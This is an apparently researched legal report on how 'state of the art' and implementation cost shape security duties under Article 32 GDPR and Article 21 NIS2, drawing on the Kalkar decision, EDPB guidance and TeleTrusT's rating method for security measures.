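# "State of the Art" and Cost of Implementation in GDPR and NIS2 Security Duties, and What They Could Mean for Frontier AI Safeguards

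## What Article 32 GDPR and Article 21 NIS2 require

European Union law requires nearly every organisation that handles personal data, and many that run services on which society depends, to protect their systems and information against attack and accident. Most of this obligation comes from two provisions. Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the security of personal data. Article 21 of the NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law adopted in December 2022, governs the security of networks and information systems in sectors such as drinking water and medicines. Both provisions require security that is "appropriate" to the risk, rather than a fixed level of protection, and both list factors for judging what is appropriate. Two factors appear in both lists. The first is the state of the art, a level of protection that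 lawyers usually place between established practice and untested research. The second is the cost of implementation, meaning the money, time and staff needed to introduce and maintain a measure.

Neither law defines "state of the art" or "cost of implementation". In *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'*, the legal scholar Sandra Schmitz found that EU legislation on medical devices, radio equipment and machinery also uses "state of the art" without a standard definition. The phrase has since entered the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, so its meaning now matters to AI developers too.

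### The two duties

Under Article 32 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), an organisation must implement "appropriate technical and organisational measures" that "ensure a level of security appropriate to the risk". Technical and organisational measures are everything an organisation does to protect data, from encryption to staff training. The article gives four examples:

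- pseudonymising data (replacing names with codes, for instance) and encrypting them;
- keeping systems confidential, intact, available and resilient;
- restoring access to data promptly after an incident;
- regularly testing whether the measures work.

The words "inter alia as appropriate" introduce this list, so the measures in it are examples rather than minimum requirements. An organisation may conclude that some of its data do not need encryption, provided the overall level of security still suits the risk. When assessing that risk, it must consider in particular accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of data, and unauthorised disclosure or access.

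Article 21 of NIS2 requires entities to take "appropriate and proportionate technical, operational and organisational measures" (quoted from *Chapter IV*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's edition of the directive). These must manage the risks to an entity's systems and prevent or limit the effect of incidents on the people and services that rely on it. The measures must cover at least ten areas: policies on risk analysis and system security; incident handling; backups, disaster recovery and crisis management; supply chain security; secure purchasing, development and maintenance; checks on whether the measures work; basic cyber hygiene and training; cryptography; staff security, access control and asset management; and, where appropriate, multi-factor authentication and secured communications.

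An entity therefore cannot leave out backups or supplier security because they are expensive. But the minimum mainly determines which topics an entity must cover, rather than how strong its measures must be. For example, Article 21 requires policies on cryptography but does not name an algorithm or a key length. The level of protection required under each heading still depends on the general factors, which compare as follows.

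| Factor | Article 32 GDPR | Article 21 NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | State of the art | State of the art |
| Standards | Not among the factors; an approved code of conduct or certification can help to show compliance | Relevant European and international standards, where applicable |
| Cost | Costs of implementation | Cost of implementation |
| Circumstances | Nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing | The entity's exposure to risks, and its size |
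| Risk | Likelihood and severity of risks to people's rights and freedoms | Likelihood and severity of incidents, including their societal and economic impact |

NIS2 splits its factors between two sentences. The sentence on the level of security lists the state of the art, standards and cost, while the one on proportionality lists the entity's exposure to risk, its size, and the likelihood and severity of incidents. This division should make little difference, since recital 81 also treats the state of the art and cost as matters of proportionality.

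The more important difference is that NIS2 lets an entity's size count directly. Article 32 does not mention size, so a small clinic with thousands of psychiatric files cannot rely on being small. It can cite the cost of a security measure, but only weighed against the risks to its patients. The GDPR recital on security, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 32*, places the state of the art and cost "in relation to the risks and the nature of the personal data".

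### Who must comply, and whom the laws protect

Article 32 GDPR binds both controllers and processors directly. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. A hospital that keeps patient records is a controller, and the company that hosts those records on its servers is a processor. *The common EU approach to personal data and cybersecurity regulation* (Mantelero, Vaciago and colleagues, 2020) describes this extension of responsibility to processors as a feature of the Regulation. Article 32 has no size threshold and no list of sectors.

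NIS2 is narrower than the GDPR. As a directive, it addresses the member states, which must ensure through national law that organisations take the required measures. EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) generally covers public and private bodies in listed sectors that are at least medium-sized, which in EU usage starts at about 50 staff, or at a turnover and balance sheet above €10 million. The annexes, which Prighter reproduces, include water suppliers and the makers of medicines and of medical devices that are critical in a public health emergency. The directive also covers some bodies whatever their size, including providers of public communications networks, operators of the registries and name servers that keep internet addresses working, and any body that is a country's only provider of a service essential to society or the economy.

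The directive divides these organisations into essential and important entities. Essential entities are, broadly, the large organisations in the more critical sectors, plus certain others such as central government bodies and top-level domain registries. The rest are important entities. Article 21 applies to both in the same words, and the division mainly affects how closely the authorities supervise them. In both, the management body must approve the security measures, oversee their implementation and take training, and national law must make it possible to hold its members liable for infringements.

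The two laws also protect different interests. Article 32 concerns risk to "the rights and freedoms of natural persons", meaning the individuals whose data an organisation holds. NIS2 defines risk as "the potential for loss or disruption caused by an incident", and Article 21 focuses on the effects on the service's recipients, other services, and society and the economy at large. If an attacker copies a hospital's patient files, this is close to the worst case under the GDPR. It is also an incident under NIS2, because the data are no longer confidential, but the hospital can continue treating patients. If the attacker instead stops the pumps of a waterworks without touching personal data, NIS2 applies and the GDPR does not.

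Many organisations have to comply with both laws, since NIS2 applies without prejudice to the GDPR. One risk assessment may not be enough for both, because a measure that is adequate for keeping a service running may not adequately protect the people whose records the service handles.

### Why lawmakers chose open terms

As Mantelero and colleagues describe it, the GDPR sets no specific group of security measures and leaves controllers and processors to identify the right ones using the factors in Article 32. It does not, for example, require a particular encryption standard, a minimum password length or nightly backups. Schmitz thinks lawmakers obviously wanted to leave room for improvement over time, since a provision that fixed a level of technology would soon be out of date. Article 32 also applies to organisations as different as a village dentist and a multinational bank, and any single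 list would be excessive for the dentist or too weak for the bank. Recital 82 of NIS2 reflects the same concern when it calls for "due account" to be taken of how widely entities differ in their exposure to risk.

The drawback is uncertainty. Schmitz notes that the GDPR and the first NIS Directive offer no further method for working out what the state of the art requires. An organisation has to make the judgement itself, and may find out whether a regulator agrees only after something has gone wrong.

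NIS2 partly addresses this difficulty. Article 21(5) required the European Commission to adopt, by 17 October 2024, detailed technical requirements for certain mostly digital businesses, including cloud providers, data centres, online marketplaces and social networks. The reason, according to Recital 84, is their cross-border nature. The Commission may also adopt such requirements for other sectors. All entities covered by NIS2 therefore have an open-ended duty, and some must also follow detailed rules, which are easier to revise than the directive.

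### "Taking into account" and "complying with"

In both articles, the phrase "taking into account" governs the state of the art and the cost, while "shall" governs the measures and the level of security they must achieve. This wording is weaker than Schmitz's opening statement that EU legal instruments commonly demand security "brought up to the level of ‘state of the art’". An organisation must find out what the state of the art offers, weigh it against cost and risk, and arrive at an appropriate level of security. Choosing something less advanced for good reasons after that assessment does not in itself breach the duty, but failing to find out what the state of the art offers does.

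Schmitz's fuller account comes closer to this. She treats the state of the art as an objective benchmark, independent of what a particular operator can afford, but accepts that high costs can justify departing from it. On her reading, the state of the art is the starting point and anything less needs a reason. This suits a hospital or a bank, but it suits a sports club's mailing list less well, because an older and simpler measure may be appropriate there from the outset. In practice, the two readings converge as the risk rises, because an operator that weighs the factors honestly has little reason to choose a weaker measure when the possible harm is grave and the better measure is affordable.

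Buying the most advanced product on the market does not satisfy the duty if the resulting security is still inadequate for the risk.

Organisations have to document this weighing. The words "taking into account" contain no duty to keep records, but under the GDPR's accountability principle, in Article 5, a controller must be able to demonstrate that it observes the data protection principles, which include security. Mantelero and colleagues accordingly place data security within the wider accountability framework. A controller with no record of the options it considered, or of its reasons for rejecting the stronger ones, will struggle to show that it considered them. Under NIS2, the record comes from the requirements that entities have policies on risk analysis and on assessing their measures, and that management approve those measures.

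Organisations must also weigh these factors more than once. Article 25 of the GDPR, on *Data protection by design and by default*, opens with the same factors as Article 32 and requires controllers to apply them both when they plan the processing and while it goes on. Article 32 has no such wording, but its example of regular testing suggests the same duty. The first NIS Directive did not specify timing either, but Schmitz infers a continuing duty from the purpose of the rules, because a measure that nobody updates soon stops being appropriate to the risk.

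German law on critical infrastructure uses stronger wording. Section 8a of the Act on the Federal Office for Information Security (the BSI Act), introduced by the IT Security Act of 2015, required operators of critical infrastructure to take appropriate precautions against failures of their IT systems, and in doing so they should *comply with* the state of the art. The provisions that put NIS2 into German law keep this verb, and have applied since 6 December 2025, according to Hessel and Schneider in *Cybersecurity*. Under section 30 of the new act, as reproduced in *Konzepte in Bezug auf die Risikoanalyse* by the software vendor Cyberday, measures "sollen den Stand der Technik einhalten" (should comply with the state of the art), should take European and international standards into account ("berücksichtigen"), and must ("müssen") rest on an approach that covers all hazards.

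The German legislature therefore had the directive's softer verb available but used it only for standards. Article 5 of NIS2 permits this because it allows member states to maintain a higher level of cybersecurity than the directive requires. The German rule is still not absolute. The government's 2025 bill in the Bundestag graded the intensity of the measures by category of entity to keep them proportionate, and "sollen" in German statutes normally binds but leaves room for exceptions in unusual cases. A German entity that falls below the state of the art therefore has to explain why its case is exceptional, whereas under the wording of Article 21 it would have to show that it weighed the state of the art properly and reached an appropriate result.

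### Where the wording comes from, and whether it is about to change

Article 17 of Directive 95/46, the 1995 data protection directive that the GDPR replaced, already required security appropriate to the risks of the processing and the nature of the data, and already listed the state of the art and cost as factors. The GDPR kept both, added the scope, context and purposes of the processing, and extended the duty to processors. The first NIS Directive of 2016 required operators of essential services and digital service providers to ensure appropriate security "having regard to the state of the art". As Schmitz sets out, concern about cost appeared in recital 53, which warned against disproportionate financial and administrative burdens. NIS2 moved cost into the operative text. It also dropped the distinction between operators and digital providers, which is described as obsolete in recital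 6 (in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter I*).

Pending reforms would not change these factors. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* summarises the proposed GDPR amendments and does not list Article 32 among the provisions affected. Those amendments are not yet law, and member states agreed their negotiating position only on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In Article 21 of NIS2, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would change only paragraph 5, to bar member states from adding technical, methodological or sectoral requirements where the Commission has adopted its own detailed rules.

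## What "state of the art" means

The idea that the state of the art lies between established practice and untested research comes from a German judgment on nuclear power. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection authorities, has since drawn on it for the GDPR. This ranking does not specify how much evidence a new measure needs before it counts as state of the art, and the definitions in use differ on that point.

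### The Kalkar decision

In December 1972 German authorities granted a first partial permit for a nuclear plant at Kalkar, a fast breeder reactor that would produce plutonium. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked. Under the Atomic Energy Act, an applicant had to take every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". An administrative court in North Rhine-Westphalia thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and the question went to the country's highest court.

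In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act's open wording. It reasoned that rigid rules would hold back both technical development and the protection of citizens. To explain what the Act required, the court compared three ways a legislature can tie a legal duty to technology.

If a statute refers to the generally accepted rules of technology, an agency or court only has to find out what most practitioners think. This is fairly easy, but the law lags behind new developments. If a statute refers to the state of the art, a measure does not need general recognition and practical confirmation. The law then keeps up better, but agencies and courts find it harder to establish the facts. The Atomic Energy Act went further and referred to the state of science and technology.

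At this highest level, the applicant must take the precautions that are necessary according to the latest science. If these are not yet technically feasible, the authority must refuse the licence. Schmitz likewise describes this level as covering the latest knowledge, whether or not it is feasible and available. According to a passage of the decision quoted in BMUV's *Constitution and Laws*, a page from the German environment ministry, the authority may license a plant only if it can "practically" rule out the hazards. The court accepted a residual risk, provided that the probability of an accident was as low as possible. The more serious the potential harm, the lower that probability had to be.

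The two upper levels differ most clearly when a necessary measure is one that nobody can yet supply. Under a law that refers to the state of the art, an organisation does not fall short of that standard by failing to use such a measure. A reactor operator in the same position is refused a licence to build. Article 32 of the GDPR can also prevent a risky use of data, but the reason would be that the resulting security is not appropriate to the risk.

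German practice later defined the three levels in more detail. The table follows the definitions in *Technische Regeln im Spannungsfeld zwischen Selbstverwaltung und gesetzlichen Vorgaben* (2005), an article in energie | wasser-praxis, a trade magazine for gas and water suppliers.

| Level | Whose view counts | Proof in practice | Weight of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Prevailing view of experts, users, consumers and public authorities | Needed, or expected within a foreseeable time | Considered |
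| State of the art | Prevailing view of leading experts | Not listed as a condition; success must appear assured | Considered, but secondary in some areas |
| State of science and technology | Leading experts in science and technology | Not listed as a condition; the newest defensible findings count | None when averting danger; secondary when taking precautions |

There are two reasons to be cautious about using the decision to define "state of the art". The Atomic Energy Act used the highest level, so the court described the middle level, "state of the art", only for comparison and never had to apply it. The two levels are also easy to confuse in English, because BMUV's translation calls the highest one the "state-of-the-art of science and technology".

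### From the reactor to the GDPR

The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) discuss the state of the art in paragraphs 18 to 22. They interpret Article 25, but paragraph 18 treats the term as the same benchmark that Article 32 uses for security. The German test appears only in a footnote, where the Board cautiously writes that Kalkar "may provide the foundation" for a method of defining the concept objectively. The Board then adopts the test's middle level, which it describes as technology that "exists in the market and is most effective in achieving the objectives identified".

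Under the firmer main text, controllers must take account of current progress in the technology available on the market and know the risks and opportunities it brings for data protection. The Board calls the state of the art a "dynamic concept" that controllers must assess continuously. A measure that once protected people adequately may no longer do so, and a controller that neglects to keep up may breach Article 25. The concept also covers organisational measures such as training and internal policies, since poor organisation can undermine good technology. Recognised standards may indicate the state of the art in a given field.

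The Constitutional Court had also spoken of "dynamic protection", but in its account, a legislature that uses open terms leaves the difficult task of deciding what they require to the authorities and, if there is a dispute, to the courts. For a reactor, the authority does this before construction, when it decides on the licence. The GDPR has no such licence for ordinary data processing, so the controller first judges what is required, and the authority reviews that judgement later, if at all.

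It is somewhat doubtful whether a German test can be used for EU law. Schmitz argues that it can, because it is abstract and does not depend on any one field of technology. In 2005, energie | wasser-praxis took the opposite view of such open clauses in European law, arguing that no generally accepted rules of technology exist for all member states. Without common rules, the test would have no lower boundary, since a measure could be routine in one country and new in another. The objection is weaker for software and encryption, where much the same products and international standards are used across the EU, and stronger for organisational practices, such as how a hospital vets its staff. In any case, EU legislators chose the open clause, so the remaining question is what it requires.

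### Three definitions and the untested product

The German IT security association TeleTrusT (2023) publishes a widely used guideline. Its short definition of "state of the art" is the "best performance of an IT security measure available on the market", judged by the security goal that the law sets. The EDPB's very similar wording is probably not a coincidence, since the EDPB cites an earlier version of the guideline and calls the highest level "existing scientific knowledge and research", an expression that TeleTrusT says it chose to keep the levels apart. Schmitz quotes a longer definition that also appears in TeleTrusT's text, where a footnote traces it to work by the lawyer Karsten Bartels, who co-leads the association's task force. The agreement between the three sources is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

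The data protection scholar Annika Selzer defines state-of-the-art measures differently, as advanced, proven and mature, but not yet established. Schmitz quotes the market definition and also argues that the state of the art corresponds at least to the best available technique.

For any one objective, "most effective" describes only one measure, or a few equally good ones, and all others fall below the benchmark. "Advanced" covers a group of measures, some better than others. "At least the best available technique" sets a minimum that measures can exceed.

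Selzer's "not yet established" adds an upper limit. Taken literally, it has the odd effect that a measure drops out of the state of the art once most organisations have adopted it, even if nobody has invented a better one. TeleTrusT's guideline has a similar problem. It describes a life cycle in which a measure starts as research, becomes state of the art when it enters the market, and passes to the generally accepted rules as it spreads. Yet under the guideline's short definition, a common measure remains state of the art as long as it is the most effective available. The sensible solution is to treat the levels as minimum requirements that can overlap. A measure that everyone uses can then satisfy both the generally accepted rules and the state of the art until something better appears.

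The definitions diverge most over a product that is on sale but that nobody has tested in practice.

TeleTrusT's guideline gives two answers on whether a newly launched product is state of the art. Under its life cycle, a measure becomes state of the art when it reaches market maturity "or at least" when a vendor launches it, so a new product would qualify immediately. But one of the guideline's later criteria for a state-of-the-art product is that it must have been "tested successfully in practice". The guideline also places measures whose effect has not yet been tested in practice at the research level, and a newly launched product may still fit that description.

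The EDPB's footnote requires a product to be on the market and to be the most effective. Launching a product meets only the first condition. Nobody can show that an untested product is the most effective, but the footnote does not require evidence from practical use, so laboratory tests or expert analysis could presumably provide it. An untested product does not meet Selzer's definition because it is not proven.

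Schmitz's position is less clear. She writes that technology regularly reaches the state of the art when it is mature enough for the market and a vendor launches it, which favours a new product. Her comparison with environmental law suggests the opposite. She cites the German Federal Immission Control Act, which defines the state of the art by a technique's "practical suitability" and gives special weight to comparable processes that have succeeded in operation. Under that statute, a new product could rely on evidence from similar ones, but an entirely novel design would have little evidence to support it.

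The Kalkar decision does not resolve the matter. In the English translation, the state of the art "does not require" general recognition and practical confirmation. Schmitz paraphrases the decision as saying that these "alone are not decisive". The first wording makes practical experience unnecessary, while the second treats it as one kind of evidence among others.

The better view is that a measure must be backed by real evidence that it works, from whatever source suits that kind of measure. If being on sale were enough, any vendor could raise the legal benchmark for a whole industry by putting a product in its catalogue. Requiring long and widespread use, on the other hand, would turn the state of the art into the generally accepted rules and bring back the lag that the court identified. PANELFIT's *Effectiveness of measures*, guidance from an EU-funded research project on data protection,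 takes a similar position. It says that a controller may not ignore new measures, but that nobody can oblige it to adopt one that exists only in a research paper and that no one has tested or made usable in operation. BAFU's *Rechtsgutachten Stand der Technik*, a legal opinion for the Swiss environment office, draws a similar line between its highest level, which extends to techniques not yet tried in operation, and its middle level, which covers techniques that businesses can use in practice on economically acceptable terms.

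### Why the criterion is objective

TeleTrusT, like Schmitz, calls the state of the art "purely objective", meaning that it does not depend on an organisation's money, staff or skills. If a village clinic and a national hospital group hold the same kind of patient file, the state of the art in encrypting it is the same for both.

Schmitz concludes from the structure of the law that a technology is "available" when it is available on the market in general. The GDPR lists the cost of implementation separately from the state of the art, and the first NIS Directive dealt with financial burdens in a recital. If the state of the art already depended on each organisation's budget, the separate mention of cost would be largely redundant, and a poor organisation's lack of money would count in its favour twice. German law shows that a legislature can also take individual means into account. The Telemedia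 Act, as TeleTrusT describes it, required online services to protect their equipment within their technical and economic means and also to consider the state of the art.

The clinic therefore cannot argue that an old encryption product is the state of the art for an organisation of its size. It has to justify falling below the benchmark, and how far cost can justify that is a separate question.

Schmitz is not entirely consistent here. In one passage she equates the state of the art with "at least ... the best technique available to the operator in question", which would make the standard depend on the individual operator. The two statements are compatible if "available" means that the operator could obtain the technique on normal terms, whatever its budget. Her example supports this reading. A tool that a single vendor offers to its competitors only on abusive terms may not count as available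 in the strict sense, and the obstacle there is a market condition that any competitor would face.

The state of the art is an objective standard, but it can be hard to determine. Schmitz writes that as products age, the border between the state of the art and the generally accepted rules blurs, so a court or authority has to engage with technicians' disputes. The standard also depends on a measure's purpose, since the most effective way to keep a file secret may be a poor way to keep it available.

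### Neighbouring terms

Best practice usually means what respected organisations in a field already do. It is easy to confuse with the state of the art because both terms suggest something better than average. TeleTrusT places many written standards for organisational measures, which others call best practice, among the generally accepted rules because they have proved themselves and hardly change. Schmitz points out that industry associations in Germany could propose security standards for their own sectors to the national authority, and that they had an interest in getting approval for what their members already considered best practice. An authority that treats such a proposal as the state of the art may set the benchmark too low.

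Environmental law uses the standard of "best available techniques". As Schmitz sets out, Directive 2010/75/EU on industrial emissions defines each word. "Best" means most effective in achieving a high general level of environmental protection. "Available" means developed on a scale that lets the industry concerned use the technique "under economically and technically viable conditions, taking into consideration the costs and advantages", and reasonably accessible to the operator. Cost is therefore part of the definition, so a filter that no steelworks could run at a profit is not "available", even if it is very effective.

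Article 32 of the GDPR and Article 21 of NIS2 treat the state of the art and the cost of implementation as separate factors. Adopting the whole environmental definition would therefore count cost twice, first to remove an expensive measure from the benchmark and then to excuse the organisation from what was left. This limits how much Schmitz's comparison can prove. She reports a consensus that in German emissions law the state of the art is at least equal to the best available technique, but that law defines both terms by statute, and the GDPR defines neither.

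The objective criterion excludes the particular organisation's budget, but economic considerations are hard to exclude entirely. BAFU's opinion found that all four legal systems it examined take economic concerns into account at the two lower levels, in part only implicitly. A product that vendors sell at a price some customers will pay has already passed a weak economic test.

In product liability, the state of the art is a defence. Under the 1985 Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge, when it put the product into circulation, was not sufficient for anyone to discover the defect. The defence concerns what anyone could have known about a danger, while the security duties concern what an organisation could have done about it. For example, an organisation may know of a weakness before any remedy is on sale. The defence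 also applies to a single date, whereas the EDPB expects a controller to keep reassessing its measures. Patent law uses the state of the art to judge whether an invention is new.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a shop buys software for customer accounts that stores passwords with MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s. A hash function turns a password into a string of characters that is hard to turn back, so a thief who copies the database does not immediately learn the passwords. MD5 is so fast that an attacker with modern hardware can try enormous numbers of guesses, and newer functions are slow by design to prevent this. Although the software is on the market, it fails every definition of "state of the art" because it is neither the most effective measure available nor advanced. TeleTrusT says that some measures remain on sale after experts have lost confidence in them, for instance because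 attackers have compromised them or the manufacturer has ended support, and that organisations should stop using them. Such measures fall below even the generally accepted rules.

End-to-end email encryption is a more difficult case. The sender's device encrypts the message and only the recipient's device can decrypt it, so the mail servers in between cannot read it. Transport encryption, which is far more common, protects the message between servers but leaves it readable on each of them. Products for end-to-end encryption have existed since the 1990s, but most people do not use them. They fit Selzer's formula well because they are advanced, proven and mature but not established. They also fit the definitions of TeleTrusT and the EDPB if the objective is to keep the content secret. If the objective is to stop malicious attachments, they may do harm, because mail servers cannot scan encrypted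 content. Availability is also a problem that the sender cannot solve by spending more, because the recipient needs compatible software and a key. A law firm can arrange this with its corporate clients, but a city council that writes to 200,000 residents mostly cannot. The benchmark for secrecy is the same for both, but what is appropriate may differ.

A cryptographic method with a good reputation raises a different problem. Suppose the designers of a new scheme for signing digital documents, meant to prevent forgery even by a quantum computer, submit it as a candidate for a standard. It survives two years of expert review, but then someone finds an attack that greatly weakens it, and the designers withdraw it before anyone has used it.

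Nobody had put the scheme on the market, so it never reached the state of the art under the definitions that require market availability. TeleTrusT's life cycle does cover such a method, since a measure at the research level can have any degree of recognition among experts. The definition in energie | wasser-praxis has no market condition and requires only that leading experts consider success assured. The scheme might have come close to meeting that test just before the attack, although its status as a candidate suggests that the experts had not finished assessing it.

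If a vendor had put the scheme on sale a month before the attack, it would have been state of the art on TeleTrusT's life cycle for a few weeks. A requirement of proof in practice would have excluded it, but partly by luck, because ordinary use shows that a signature scheme runs reliably and reveals little about whether it can resist an undiscovered attack. The relevant proof for cryptography is that experts have tried to break a scheme and failed, and this scheme had withstood two years of such attempts. No definition can guard against an unknown weakness, but the dynamic reading adds a duty to react. A customer that bought the product in that month would have had reasonable grounds for its choice at the time, but would have had to start replacing it once the attack was public.

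In the last case, an employer installs monitoring software that records what happens on every staff computer, including which files people open and which sites they visit, and raises an alarm when the pattern resembles an attack. Such tools are effective against intruders, and TeleTrusT's guideline includes endpoint detection and network monitoring among its technical measures. They also record in detail how employees spend their day. *Scrutinising the interplay between data protection and cybersecurity* (2025), an article in the *European Data Protection Law Review*, describes this as a paradox within Article 32, because organisations install security tools to protect personal data and the tools put personal data at risk. It argues that the duty's open and technology-neutral wording hides the conflict, and that the legislator should make explicit choices about the trade-off.

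The paradox is real, and the definitions partly reveal it. The EDPB expects controllers to know how technology can create risks to data protection as well as opportunities. TeleTrusT concedes that some goals specific to data protection compete with those of IT security, and proposes that the officers responsible for each cooperate. But the definitions cannot resolve the conflict, because "most effective" ranks measures against one objective at a time. The monitoring tool can be the best available means of detecting intruders and among the worst for staff privacy. The employer has to settle the conflict under other parts of the GDPR, such as the requirement that security be appropriate and the principle that an organisation should collect no more data than it needs. It may conclude that the right choice is a tool that records less and keeps its logs for a shorter time, even though it detects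 fewer attacks. The article's case for legislation is strongest where these rules give no clear answer, because each employer must then decide for itself how closely to watch its staff to protect data.

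## How agencies and industry groups decide which measures qualify

A hospital needs more than a definition to know whether its login system is state of the art. Someone has to apply the definition to particular measures, and in Germany two bodies do this for whole industries. TeleTrusT rates security measures with a points system. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity agency, approves standards that industry sectors write for themselves and publishes a catalogue of its own requirements.

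### The TeleTrusT guideline

TeleTrusT set up a task force on the state of the art in 2015, when the IT Security Act imposed the standard on operators of critical infrastructure. According to TeleTrusT's *Task Force "State of the art (in IT security)"*, the task force belongs to the association's working group on law. It published its first guideline in 2016. English and Dutch versions followed in 2019, the English one in cooperation with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The 2019 date comes from UNINET's *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025), slides by an Austrian IT consultancy with a member on the task force.

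ENISA seems to have played a modest part in writing the guideline. ENISA's *What is "state of the art" in IT security?*, which announced the English version, credits TeleTrusT with writing it, although ENISA's director at the time also spoke of "contributing to this handbook". ENISA recommended the guideline to companies in all EU countries as practical help and added that it does not replace legal or technical advice. The announcement does not endorse the rating of any particular measure, and ENISA has since written its own guidance on NIS2.

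The 2023 English edition of TeleTrusT's guide covers 30 technical measures, from strong passwords to network segmentation, and 12 organisational ones, such as patch management. TeleTrusT aims to publish a new edition every two years. *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), by the law firm Clyde & Co, reports that the latest edition appeared in German in June 2025. Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide 'State of the Art in IT Security'* (2025) reports that it was also available in English and Dutch by October. Its additions include zero trust architecture, in which a network trusts no user or device by default and keeps checking them, and safeguards against attacks on AI systems.

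The guideline is not legally binding, but Clyde & Co reports that auditors, purchasers and supervisors often refer to it. The firm expects authorities and courts to rely on such guidance when they judge security under Article 32 of the GDPR, though it cites no decision that relied on the guideline.

### How the rating works

The method applies to technical measures. Contributors submit each measure in a standard template, with questions about how far experts recognise the measure and how far it has been proven in practice. Each question has three possible answers, one for each level of the three-level test, and every answer needs a justification. No single answer determines the level, because each question covers only part of the assessment. Each answer is worth points, and the average scores give the measure's position on a chart, with proof in practice on the horizontal axis and expert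 recognition on the vertical axis.

Multi-factor authentication can serve as an example. It requires a user to log in with at least two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a code from a phone. The questions and scores below are illustrative and do not come from TeleTrusT. An answer scores one point if it is typical of research, two if it is typical of the state of the art, and three if it is typical of the generally accepted rules of technology.

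| Dimension | Illustrative question | Illustrative answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Do leading experts recommend it? | Almost all do | 3 |
| Recognition | Do technical standards describe it? | Yes, several | 3 |
| Recognition | Do experts agree on how to implement it? | Mostly, but they dispute codes sent by text message | 2 |
| Practice | Can organisations buy mature products? | Yes, from many vendors | 3 |
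| Practice | How widely do organisations use it? | Widely, but often only for some accounts | 2 |
| Practice | Has it withstood real attacks? | Mostly, though some attackers trick users into revealing codes | 2 |

Multi-factor authentication averages 2.67 for recognition and 2.33 for practice. If a measure had to exceed 2.5 on both averages to belong to the generally accepted rules, multi-factor authentication would be state of the art, which is also where UNINET places it. But if the reviewers gave it three points instead of two for how widely organisations use it, its practice average would rise to 2.67 and it would move to the generally accepted rules. A small difference in judgement can therefore change a measure's level. TeleTrusT concedes that the boundary is difficult to draw, and UNINET's version of the chart shows it as a gradual transition.

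A single average could class a measure as state of the art even though no organisation can buy it. For example, a new encryption method that every expert recommends but nobody sells yet might score three for recognition and one for practice. Its average would be two, the score for the state of the art. Using two axes avoids this error because the method lies to the left of market entry on the chart, where TeleTrusT places research however highly experts regard it. UNINET's constructed example of a measure that is not yet state of the art is post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

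IT security experts then evaluate the contribution anonymously on an online platform, and a panel of the task force discusses the results. The panel considers the answers to the questions and checks whether the text is technically correct and up to date. If it rejects a contribution, it gives the author its reasons, and the author may revise and resubmit the text.

### Why a rating does not last

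TeleTrusT's life cycle runs from left to right on the chart. After market entry, a measure moves towards the upper right as it becomes standardised. Measures in that corner often form the basic framework of an organisation's security, but more advanced ones may replace them. If experts lose confidence in a measure, for instance after a successful attack on it, it drops to the bottom of the chart.

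For this reason, an organisation cannot show that it meets the state of the art by assessing its measures once and then installing updates. TeleTrusT expects it to compare its measures regularly with the alternatives on the market, using a transparent method, and to keep the results as evidence. Updates fix known faults in a product, but whether the product is state of the art also depends on what else is for sale. Suppose a company bought antivirus software that recognises known malicious files and has installed every update since. Meanwhile, vendors began selling endpoint detection, which monitors how programs behave on each computer and can catch attacks that nobody has catalogued. The company's software works as well as before, but it is no longer the best available protection against intruders.

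The guideline can become outdated in the same way. If researchers break a widely used measure a month after an edition comes out, the next edition may be almost two years away, although TeleTrusT allows small revisions in between.

### Weaknesses of the method

The scores measure how mature a measure is, while TeleTrusT defines the state of the art by how well a measure works. Passwords would score highly on both axes, since experts have known them for decades and almost everyone uses them, but a password alone protects an account less well than multi-factor authentication. Recognition by experts is some evidence that a measure works, but the chart does not rank measures that serve the same purpose, so the organisation has to compare them itself.

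TeleTrusT also assumes that each measure suits its purpose, without checking individual cases. It justifies this on the grounds that the guideline describes technologies, not products, and is only a starting point. This is reasonable for a document that has to serve both power stations and law offices, but a good rating therefore cannot show that a measure was the right choice for a particular organisation.

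TeleTrusT also leaves economic assessment out of the guideline, on the grounds that whether a measure is economical depends on each organisation's protection needs and costs. This is legally sound, because the state of the art is an objective standard and cost is a separate factor. In practice, though, readers get a long list of measures and little help in shortening it. In a workshop exercise in UNINET's *Anwendbarkeit der TeleTrusT Handreichung zum „Stand der Technik“ in der Praxis* (2025), for example, participants advised an imaginary electronics manufacturer with 56 employees, two of whom run all its IT. They first identified the company's risks and then looked for measures in the guideline. The model solution draws on 15 of the guideline's chapters, including those on encryption, server hardening and network monitoring, but gives no prices or order of priority, even though two people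 could hardly introduce all these measures at once.

CyberCompare's *Marktkommentar #33*, a newsletter from a TeleTrusT member that reviews security products, raises the same point about the 2025 edition. Its writer asks when the guideline helps anyone decide, given that the operator must weigh protection needs against costs and benefits in every case. He answers that it helps security staff justify their budgets. The guideline can also alert an organisation to measures it had not considered, which matters because the duty to take the state of the art into account starts with knowing what is available.

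Who writes the guideline is also a concern. The 2023 edition credits 34 people. One has no stated employer, and the others come from security vendors, IT service companies, consultancies, testing bodies, law firms, a university of applied sciences and TeleTrusT itself. No one is listed as working for a hospital, waterworks or data protection authority. Two contributors work for CrowdStrike, which sells endpoint detection software, and the guideline has a chapter on that technology.

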